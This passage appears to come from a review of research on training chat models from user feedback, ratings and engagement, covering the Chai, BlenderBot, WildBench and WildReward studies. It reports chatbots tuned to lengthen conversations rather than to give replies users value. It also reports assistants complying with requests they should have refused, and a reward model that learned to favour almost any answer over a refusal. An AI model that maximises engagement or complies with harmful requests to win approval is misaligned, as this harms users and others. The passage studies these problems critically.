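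In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that feedback looks unhelpful because the language models that judge the answers often miss the improvement. They asked one larger and one smaller model to improve answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model fixed the user's issue 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53% with feedback. When only the version written with feedback had fixed the issue, a judge that didn't see the feedback preferred that version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Shi and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 didn't reliably favour the answers that matched users' wishes until it received a list of those wishes.

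However, a language model also decided whether each issue had been fixed. It agreed only weakly with a human checker on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests with deliberately damaged answers are more convincing, because the correct repair was known and the kappa was 0.81. Feedback raised the repair rate in these tests from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one.

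Their criticism applies best to Liu and colleagues' direct comparisons of rewritten answers. It doesn't easily explain the WildBench results, because those requests were new and there was no earlier complaint for the judge to miss. So feedback seems to help a model fix the answer it was about, but may be poor material for teaching the model to answer other people.

Many complaints reflect personal preferences. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A language model classified only 48% of the feedback as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. Jin and colleagues handle this by summarising each user's preferences from past conversations. In their sample of 5,000 users, 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred fuller ones, so a model trained on everyone's complaints together could learn to give answers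 of a length that suits neither group.

### What keeps people talking and what they value

BlenderBot's more provocative replies suggest that a person can keep talking to a chatbot without valuing the conversation. But outside judges compared those replies, and the chatbot's own users might have disagreed with the judges.

The Chai app asked users for a star rating on 5% of responses, so Irvine and colleagues had some direct judgements from users. A reward model trained on these ratings lengthened conversations by at most 10%, while one trained to predict whether the user would keep talking lengthened them by up to 51%. This suggests that the replies people rate well are often not the ones that keep them talking longest. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first model had fewer examples to learn from and 84% of the ratings were the top score.

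Returning a month later is probably closer to a considered choice than replying to a single message, because the user has had time to decide. By that standard, Irvine and colleagues' thirty-day test is also evidence against making conversation length a goal, because the version with the longest conversations had the smallest increase in returning users. But people also return to things out of habit or loneliness, including things they would like to use less. Neither of the 2023 studies included a question about whether users were glad of the time they had spent. A developer could ask a random sample of users that question a week later and check whether those who had longer conversations were more likely to say yes.

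Praise and complaints can also be poor guides to what a developer should reward. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised an assistant for complying with a request it should have refused, in some cases to encourage it to go further. Users also complain about proper refusals. In *WildReward*, Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and correct for 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of their 186,000 training examples. Without the correction, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90% to 29%, while its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was the right choice, rose from 72% to 97%. It had apparently learned to favour almost any answer over a refusal.

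The correction may well be justified, because a refusal can protect other people. But it replaces the user's judgement with the developer's, and doesn't show that the users who complained would have changed their minds on reflection.
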